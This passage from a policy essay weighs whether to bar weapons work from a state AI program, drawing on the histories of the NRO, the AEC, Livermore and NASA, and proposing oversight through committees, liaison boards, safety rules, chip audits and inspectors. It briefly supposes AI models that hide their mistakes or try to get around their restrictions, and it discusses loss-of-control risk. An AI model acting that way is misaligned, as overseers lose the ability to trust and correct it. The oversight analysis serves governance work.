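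| | NRO, 1961–1975 | NRO since 1992 | AEC weapons work, 1947–1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | A few senior members | Two intelligence committees and the appropriators | An 18-member committee with its own staff |
| Budget | Hidden in Pentagon accounts | Secret, with some censored documents released | Total published, many details secret |
| Auditors and experts | Presidential advisers | Inspector general, in law since 2010 | Congress's auditors and a scientific advisory committee |
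| Courts and press | No official existence | Some records after lawsuits | Lawsuits possible, but with key evidence secret |

The AEC does better than the early NRO on all four counts, which is the best historical support for the third premise. But the gap had more to do with what each agency worked on than with how it was organized. Everyone knew that the United States had atomic bombs, whereas Eisenhower wanted to hide the satellites from Soviet leaders. From 1954, the Pentagon also had to keep the Joint Committee fully informed about its own nuclear work, which showed that one congressional committee could follow a technology into several agencies, civilian and military.

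The Pentagon's open programs also suggest that separating military work does not by itself reduce oversight. Thor, Jupiter and the Manned Orbiting Laboratory were all separate from civilian agencies, and Congress and the press often argued about them.

### Who hears about a secret program today

If a firewall pushed AI work into a special access program, the legal reporting requirements would be about the same as if the work had stayed inside the Department of Energy. Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the Pentagon from starting a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees, which are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers and the Appropriations defense subcommittees. The Secretary of Defense must also send these committees yearly reports on each program's cost and milestones.

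If the Secretary uses the waiver described earlier, the law guarantees the missing details only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, not to their staff. There are at most twelve such posts, and one person may hold more than one. Twelve members would be better than Laird's five, but they could not discuss what they know with most of the colleagues who vote on the funding.

The yearly reports may no longer be compulsory. According to a note in the same section, the duty to send them ended on December 31, 2021, under a 2016 law that cancelled many Pentagon reports to Congress. The main text of the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* still had the old wording in a copy checked in August 2026. Unless Congress has restored the duty elsewhere, only the notice before a program starts is certain. The committees can still demand more, since they write the Pentagon's budget.

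The NNSA has its own version of this law. According to an extract on govinfo, the government's publishing site, the NNSA administrator can withhold details in the same way but must give them to the chair and senior minority member of the same defense committees. The administrator can also waive the notice and the 30-day wait, which the Pentagon's law does not let the Secretary do. On paper, secret weapons work inside a civilian department therefore has slightly weaker reporting rules than secret work at the Pentagon. A third law covers special access programs at other departments and allows a similar waiver, according to another govinfo extract.

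The Pentagon also has a lighter form of special secrecy, called alternative compensatory control measures, and Congress requires reports on these programs too. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website about legislation, Congress has also barred the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' access to classified programs.

Intelligence work is subject to different rules. The National Security Act requires the President to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, the phrase Congress used for the AEC in 1946. The President must approve covert actions (secret operations that the government intends to be able to deny) in writing, and can limit the first notice of them to eight congressional leaders. If a firewall moved AI work to the NSA, the intelligence committees would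 hear about it, but the public would learn much less than it would from an ordinary Pentagon contract.

Weapons work barred from a civilian program would most likely go to the Pentagon's ordinary programs. The Intercept sued the Pentagon and got hundreds of pages of AI contracts, which was never possible with the early NRO. The 2024 defense authorization act requires yearly reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The reports need not be public, but they are required whether or not the United States has a civilian AI program.

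### Civilian AI rules and military exemptions

In the United States and Europe, civilian AI rules mostly would not apply to weapons work even if it stayed in a civilian program.

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued rules for federal agencies that use AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about someone's benefits or medical care, an agency must test the system beforehand, assess its effects and ensure that people can intervene. The rules do not apply to AI in national security systems. President Biden's rules, which these replaced, had the same exemption, and no later directive seems to have removed it.

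US law defines a national security system mainly by what it does. The term covers systems used for intelligence, for commanding troops or as part of a weapon, and systems that hold secret defense information, but not systems for routine business such as payroll. An NNSA model that designs warhead parts would therefore be exempt even though it belongs to a civilian department, while a Pentagon payroll program generally would not be.

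In October 2024 Biden gave the exempt systems their own rules by signing a memorandum on AI and national security. Its accompanying framework banned some uses, such as removing human control from nuclear launch decisions, and required extra checks on other risky uses. After January 2025 the Trump administration reviewed Biden's AI policies, and it is uncertain how much of the framework agencies still follow. Whatever remains applies to both Energy Department and Pentagon weapons models.

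The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever kind of organization is involved. The Act therefore covers an army that uses AI to screen job applicants, but not a university that builds a targeting system for an army. If a military system is later used for a civilian purpose, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion appears to be unchanged as of late 2026.

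A firewall around a state AI program would not change which rules apply to a weapons system, whether it is built inside the program or elsewhere. Most military AI is already outside the civilian rules, in the Pentagon's own programs, and the weapons work planned for the Genesis Mission would be outside them too. The third premise is wrong on this point because weapons projects that moved would not lose protections they never had.

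Outsiders who test a civilian model for dangerous behavior also learn something about any military version adapted from it. This would be true if an integrated program's weapons designers adapted the model its civilian scientists used, and it is also true when the Pentagon buys commercial AI. Companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe have to document them, and must test the most powerful ones for serious risks, even if an army is also a customer. Outsiders would lose this source of information only if the displaced program secretly trained its own frontier model, which would be difficult.

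## Weighing displacement against what a firewall protects

The last premise of the displacement argument is that if a firewall pushes much of the government's military AI work into a separate program that outsiders know less about, the country would be worse off than with an integrated program. Whether that is true depends on what the firewall protects on the civilian side, because those benefits remain even if every weapons project moves.

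### Openness and safety research

The most obvious benefit of a civilian program is that outsiders can see much of what it does. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argue for building AGI this way. They note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4% of US economic output a year, or about $100 billion in today's terms. But the Manhattan Project was secret and had a single purpose, while Apollo was public, paid for students' degrees and produced technology that both companies and the military used. They want an AGI program to follow Apollo because they think people will not adopt AI they distrust. As a warning, they cite nuclear power, which they say has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust, partly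 because people connected it with the bomb.

The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and the high cost of reactors also hurt the industry. And the public linked nuclear power to bombs even though the utilities that ran the power stations did not make them. People might distrust a civilian AI program in the same way if they know that the Pentagon uses similar models.

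A firewalled AGI program would also be much less open than NASA was. NASA could show the world a Saturn rocket without revealing how to build one, but anyone who gets a model's weights has the model. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the core researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, because Chinese spies will want the weights. The program would need this security even if nobody in it designed a weapon. Chessen and Martell, who dislike secrecy, also want the government to protect the most expensive models from theft.

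A firewall can still keep the research around the model open. Suppose safety researchers in an integrated program are studying the model's work on a warhead part and find that it hides its mistakes. They would probably have to classify the report, or at least wait for an official to remove the details. If they found the same problem in a drug-design project, they could publish within weeks, and every other AI developer could check for it. This worry is realistic because the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy rules had a similar effect on reactor research.

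I think this is the firewall's best benefit, but a firewall doesn't guarantee it. In Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed government program, technical teams report dangerous capabilities to the board, some executive branch officials, the internal auditors and a risk monitoring team, all inside the government. A charter would have to require the program to publish its safety research. It could do so without barring weapons work, but weapons staff would then have a say in the exceptions.

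### Staff and foreign partners

Some researchers will not build weapons, and a firewall gives them somewhere to work. Their number is hard to estimate. Thousands of Google employees signed the letter against Project Maven, but only a few resigned. Joseph Rotblat is usually named as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. Many of his colleagues had also joined out of fear of a German bomb, but nearly all of them stayed.

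These cases include only people who had already joined. Those who would refuse to join leave no record, and they may include many people who work on AI safety. But a firewall would attract them only if they trusted it. If the program can hand its finished model to the Pentagon, a researcher who objects to weapons has little reason to prefer that program to an integrated one.

Recruiting foreign researchers is a related problem. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, oppose a US race to superintelligence. They note that a large fraction of the top researchers such a project would need are Chinese nationals. Few of them could get clearance for weapons work, but probably few could get past the security around the model weights either. A firewall would help more in recruiting citizens of allied countries.

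A firewall might also make it easier for allied governments to take part. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together with companies. He argues that this would be more legitimate and peaceful, and less prone to misuse, than a project run by a company or a single country. But his argument relies on several governments being involved, so it would apply to some extent even if the project did military work.

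Allies do join weapons projects. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner wants a coalition modeled on that agreement that would include Britain, Japan and South Korea, among others. But the Quebec partnership is not an encouraging precedent, because the 1946 law that created the Atomic Energy Commission cut Britain off from most nuclear information, and Britain had to build its own bomb.

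Some institutions would find a civilian program much easier to join. Japan's national science council has opposed military research since 1950, and European universities that depend on Horizon grants are used to civilian-only rules. Barring weapons work would therefore probably help attract universities and individual scientists, but do little to attract allied governments, which mostly want the military protection too.

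### How a rival would see it

A firewall may also make the program less frightening to China. Chessen and Martell think calling an AGI program a peaceful scientific effort would lower the risk of a militarized race. This might work for a program with modest products, but it is much less likely to work for AGI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think superintelligence would speed up all future military research, so a country that had it alone could threaten every other country, whatever the system was built for. They describe a US Manhattan Project for AI as a large desert compound that satellites could easily spot, and expect China to act before the project succeeded. China could steal information, tamper with training runs, attack the cooling or power systems through the internet, or in the worst case fire missiles at the data centers. A Chinese planner who believed this would care how capable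 the model was and how quickly the Pentagon could get a copy. The program's charter would matter to him mainly if it made getting that copy difficult.

Suppose Beijing announced a state AGI program and barred its staff from weapons work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the Pentagon already lists Tencent and Alibaba, best known for messaging and online shopping, as Chinese military companies. The officials who made that list seem unlikely to trust the program because its charter ruled out weapons work.

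The firewall could even make things worse if the rival found a secret military program next to the civilian one. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then ran much of its secret germ weapons program through Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Western governments learned how large the program was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. After that, they had good reason to suspect any Soviet laboratory that claimed to be making vaccines. NASA suffered a smaller embarrassment of this kind in 1960, when the Soviet Union exposed its false claim that a downed U-2 spy plane had been doing weather research.

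An American AI program would not face quite the same problem. Everyone knows that the Pentagon buys AI, so a separate military program would not shock China. But China would be alarmed to learn that the program was much larger than Washington had admitted, or that it was using the civilian program's computers. Either discovery would make China doubt the civilian program too, whereas it would have assumed the worst about an integrated program from the start.

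Secrecy is also a problem for the arrangement that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer, in which each great power holds back because the others could sabotage its project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worry that such a standoff is stable only if countries can see each other's AI projects well. A hidden second program that trained its own frontier models would make it harder for them to do so. If the military only adapted copies of existing models, satellites could detect little under any arrangement.

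Barnett and Scher also rate the overall risks of a US national project, but they don't rate civilian and military versions separately. They give it a high risk of war, of losing control of AI and of lasting harm such as authoritarian rule, but a low risk of misuse by people outside government, since the project could keep its models from spreading. Much of the danger they describe comes from the arms race, so a civilian program trying to win the same race would cause much of it too.

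A firewall would probably do little to reassure a rival without inspections. Inspections would make it somewhat reassuring, but most of that reassurance would come from the inspections themselves.

### A military program without the safety team

Military projects may also lose safety expertise when they move out of the civilian program. That program would have many of the people who know how to test an advanced model for deception or keep it from acting outside its instructions. If the firewall keeps them off military projects, the Pentagon has to hire its own experts from a small pool, often at lower pay. A possible precedent is Total Information Awareness, which may have lost its privacy research when it moved to an intelligence office.

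Buying a well-tested model would only partly solve this. Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards a developer trained into a model, and the military may want to remove some of them, for example so that the model will answer a soldier's questions about explosives. Somebody then has to test the new version in its new setting, and the people who tested the original may be barred from seeing it.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an integrated program has a 2% chance of a serious loss of control over ten years. With a firewall, the civilian program does fewer risky things, so its chance falls to 1.5%, but the military program has less skilled safety staff and its chance is 3%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is

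1 − (0.985 × 0.97) ≈ 4.5%

which is more than double the 2% for one program. To match the integrated program, the military one would have to get its chance down to about 0.5%, a third of the civilian program's.

These numbers are invented, and the comparison is biased against the firewall if the military would have run its own frontier models anyway, because the additional risk would then exist with or without a firewall. The comparison also assumes that the safety team in an integrated program would have real influence over weapons projects. Even so, a displaced program at the frontier could easily reduce safety by more than openness improves it.

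A charter could reduce this drawback by letting safety researchers work on military systems voluntarily. The Space Act allowed something similar in reverse, letting military officers serve at NASA on loan. But making a weapon more reliable also makes it more useful, so the exception could gradually come to permit the work the charter bars. A reasonable limit might be to let researchers test military models and report failures, but leave repairs to the military's own engineers. Some staff would still object, and they should be free to refuse.

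### The debate over an AGI megaproject

No well-known participant in the debate about a government AGI program makes the displacement argument, and most of the reasons they give would apply with or without a firewall.

The day after the U.S.-China Commission's proposal came out, Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded by calling the race to AGI a "suicide race" (*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, 2024). He argues that a system better than people at every kind of thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself rapidly, and that nobody knows how to control the result. He objects to building AGI at all, whether in a civilian or a military laboratory, so a firewall would not satisfy him.

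Tegmark wants the United States to build "Tool AI", meaning useful systems that stay under human control, for industry, science, education, health care and defense. If Congress took his advice, there would be no AGI program to put a firewall around, and the Pentagon would still have AI tools. If he is right that training AGI is the main danger, displacement would be a disaster if it led the Pentagon to train a second AGI, but would hardly matter if it led the Pentagon to buy ordinary commercial software.

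Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang come closer to the argument's first premise. They reject a voluntary international pause because militaries want the hazardous abilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Something similar could happen inside one government if Congress barred weapons work in a single agency and left the Pentagon's demand alone. But they are writing about rival countries, which have no common legislature, whereas Congress can investigate both the civilian and military programs and cut off funding for either.

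Chessen and Martell write most directly about what civilian leadership protects, but they do not propose barring weapons work, and they want the program's data to serve defense as well as civilian uses. They also praise Apollo for producing guidance technology that both civilian and defense programs could use. That technology came from Draper's missile laboratory at MIT, so Apollo was less separate from weapons work than its reputation suggests.

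Their proposal is a useful third option, in which a civilian could run a mostly public program that still does some defense work. The country would get part of the trust and some of the foreign partners without forcing the weapons work out. But the program would lose staff who refuse to work beside weapons designers, and its civilian side would gradually have to accept more secrecy. People who like the Apollo model should say whether they also want the prohibition, because the displacement argument applies only if they do.

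Aschenbrenner wants the opposite of a firewall. His view strengthens the first premise, since a government that expects its whole arsenal to become obsolete would not give up military AI just because one agency is barred from building it. He also thinks the first military uses should be defensive, such as protecting the country against superhuman hackers. A firewall could delay this work, which many firewall supporters would want to keep.

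He favors a crash program but also cares about oversight. He points out that most of Congress, and even the Vice President, did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. He would also offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. A rival might find these promises from an openly military project about as convincing as a civilian charter, or perhaps slightly more so because the project's backers admit what it is for.

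Another argument for a firewall is that it limits the concentration of power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging all Western efforts would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. A firewall would put the best model and the country's weapons under separate directors, whereas an integrated program would put both under one. But both directors would work for the President, so the split protects better against an ambitious official than against an ambitious President.

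### Livermore and the hydrogen bomb

Supporters of a firewall can also argue that an integrated program does more weapons work than the state originally wanted, which the break-even formula represents as g. The best-known example is the second nuclear weapons laboratory that the Atomic Energy Commission opened at Livermore, California.

Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since the war. Truman ordered the commission to go ahead in 1950, but Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly. He left in 1951 and campaigned for a second laboratory. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the commission's physics laboratory at Berkeley, backed him, as did the Air Force and Senator McMahon of the Joint Committee. Oppenheimer's scientific advisers opposed it because they thought it would take people away from Los Alamos.

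The commission gave in, and the Livermore laboratory opened in September 1952 as a branch of Lawrence's laboratory. Its first director was Herbert York, a 30-year-old Berkeley physicist. Two months later, Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device without Livermore's help. Livermore's first two test devices, in 1953, both fizzled.

Livermore then became very good at designing weapons. It designed a warhead small enough for the Polaris missile, which was launched from submarines. It also ran Project Plowshare, a program to use nuclear explosions to dig harbors and free natural gas, which carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. In the early 1980s Teller interested members of the Reagan administration in a Livermore design for a laser powered by a nuclear bomb, but the laser never became a weapon.

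This history partly supports the claim. Lawrence's laboratory did basic physics, and it supplied Livermore with its director and many of its early staff. If a different agency had paid for the physics, moving those people into bomb design would have taken more effort. Plowshare also gave bomb designers civilian reasons to keep testing. Moving from civilian to weapons work would be easier with AI, because a weapons designer would need only an account to use the civilian program's best model.

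But Teller's campaign might have worked just as well if the commission had not existed. The Air Force had begun looking into its own weapons laboratory, and the commission knew this when it agreed to open Livermore. A separate military agency would also have had ambitious scientists and allies in Congress. The rivalry that followed Livermore's opening was between two weapons laboratories, and the Pentagon could have run two as easily as the commission did. So Livermore shows that weapons laboratories create demand for their own work, but it is weaker evidence that combining them with civilian science does so.

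The Air Force's plan is the part most relevant to displacement because, if the commission had refused, some hydrogen bomb work would probably have moved to a military laboratory, where the Joint Committee and the scientific advisers would at first have had less influence. The commission kept the work by agreeing to do more of it. Managers of an integrated AI program should expect similar pressure. Whenever they turn down a project, the Pentagon can offer to do it alone, so they may accept projects that a firewall would have let them refuse without an argument.

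### One committee for both programs

A firewall would be much easier to defend if Congress could watch the military program as closely as the civilian one. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy followed nuclear work in two agencies, and a modern committee might do the same for AI.

The closest current proposal is *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. A joint select committee has members from both chambers of Congress and takes up a particular subject, usually for a limited time. The paper calls for one because of the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That is a different worry from secret weapons work, but the two are connected because automated research could begin in either a civilian or a military laboratory. A committee that could see only one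 kind of laboratory would miss the risk in the other.

The idea has had some support in Congress. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that in September 2026 House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI if they won the chamber. In October Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, declined to rule it out. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs have since lobbied against the select committee to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on December 1, and Schumer has not taken a position. House members from both parties have also started an AI safety caucus, but it is voluntary and has no power to demand documents.

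A new AI committee would also need Congress to give it access to the Pentagon's reports on special access programs, which go to the defense committees. Without them, it would know a great deal about the civilian program and very little about the displaced work. It would need staff with the right clearances and some control over money. Most joint committees can hold hearings but cannot send bills to the floor. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was powerful because it could send bills to the floor.

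The same comparison also shows a risk, because that committee devoted much of its effort to asking for more bombs. Members who specialize in a technology tend to become its supporters. Limiting members to a few years on the committee would partly address this, though the committee would lose some expertise. The House and Senate intelligence committees have both had such limits at times.

### Liaison bodies

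The executive branch could also connect the two programs itself. Congress tried to do this with NASA. According to *Birth of NASA*, lawmakers were concerned about the relationship between space technology and national defense, so they added a Civilian-Military Liaison Committee to the Space Act to get the two sides to share what they learned. In 1959, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Look at the US Space Effort* compared the lawmakers to someone who builds a picture window facing a noisy street and then has to buy drapes.

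The President appointed the committee's chairman, and NASA and the Pentagon sent equal numbers of members. If the heads of the two agencies could not settle a dispute, either could take it to the President. The committee could discuss problems and pass on information but could not order anyone to act. Its members often lacked the power to commit their own agencies, so the real decisions happened elsewhere. Its clearest failure was that NASA wasted money on the Vega upper stage.

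In 1960 NASA and the Pentagon largely replaced the old committee with an Aeronautics and Astronautics Coordinating Board, which they set up by agreement. The committee still existed on paper until 1965. The new board's chairmen were Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, and Herbert York, who had left Livermore and now directed the Pentagon's research. Its members were managers who could carry out the board's agreements in their own agencies. Specialist panels did much of the work. One panel, which grew out of a group of five people from each side that first met in August 1959, regularly compiled and exchanged information about both sides' uncrewed spacecraft.

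The board was clearly better at avoiding waste. But neither body was meant to restrain the military, and neither had a member whose job was to represent the public. The most sensitive matters also bypassed routine coordination. NASA and the NRO made separate secret agreements about cameras and photographs, and when McNamara tried to take over Gemini in 1962, he and Webb settled it themselves.

Higher-level councils have not done much better. The Space Review, looking back at earlier White House space councils, doubted that a new one would coordinate policy successfully. An AI liaison board should therefore consist of officials who can stop a training run or withdraw a model, and include at least one person from outside both programs. Without an outsider, the board would probably make it easier for the military to get what it needs from the civilian program, which may be useful but is close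 to the opposite of what supporters of a firewall want.

### Shared safety rules

Congress could also make both programs follow the same safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals would be a reasonable start. Besides new training runs, her board would rule on any expansion of what the models may do. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased the effective computing behind a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. (Effective computing also counts gains from better methods.)

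The trigger based on computing would mostly miss a displaced program. By her account, OpenAI planned to test its models at every doubling of effective computing, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A military fine-tuning run might add 1% to the computing that went into the original model. The Pentagon would need a hundred such runs on the same model to reach even a doubling, though a single run might be enough to give it a dangerous ability. The list of abilities would be much more useful for the military program, as would a new trigger whenever a model moves from one program to the other.

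Her ideas about warnings would be useful across the firewall too. She suggests copying CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence that in its first year cut the time messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. If military engineers found their copy of the model trying to get around its restrictions, the civilian program would need to know within hours, because it would be running the original. She also wants a channel through which staff can formally dispute safety decisions, with someone else speaking for them so they can stay anonymous. Staff in a secret program need this most, since they can't go to a journalist.

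The Pentagon would resist a board that could halt its projects during a war. A compromise would let the board veto the training of new frontier models in either program, but only allow it to test and report on the models the military adapts. That would leave most weapons decisions with the Pentagon and give the board control over the step that Tegmark and others fear most.

### Records and inspectors

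Rules like these are hard to enforce without records of what each program is doing. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centers should receive detailed but anonymous reports of how their owners use the chips. In one version, an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is calculating. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody has tampered with the chips and that the numbers match.

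Chip records could work well for detecting a secret frontier training run, but they would be nearly useless for detecting whether someone is fine-tuning a model, which is a much smaller job, or running a finished one. They would therefore help show that the Pentagon is not training a rival AGI, but they would not show how it uses the models it already has.

A register of model transfers would fill some of that gap. Each entry could list the version, who received it, what tests it passed and what changes the recipient made. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium, but their method relies on material leaving one place when it moves to another. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. The register would be reliable only if the civilian program controlled every copy at the source, for example by encrypting the weights to run only on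 approved machines.

Inspectors would then have to look at the military systems themselves, so some inspectors would need clearance for special access programs. They should not work for the people they inspect, as the NRO's inspector general once did. Hastings-Woodhouse makes a similar point about AI, asking for a team that estimates the risks of catastrophe and is separate from the people who manage those risks.

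Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems might one day do some of this inspecting. An AI could read a facility's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was following the rules, so it could not leak secrets the way a person might. They call the idea speculative, and someone would have to make sure that the inspecting AI was honest. The idea is still worth testing within one country before relying on it internationally, because two agencies of one government can agree on how to build the system more easily than the United States and China can.

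Inspectors can find a problem but cannot usually make the Pentagon fix it. Congress could give their findings some force by withholding part of the military program's money each year until the inspectors certify that they had full access. The Senate Intelligence Committee did something similar when it froze the NRO's building money in 1994.
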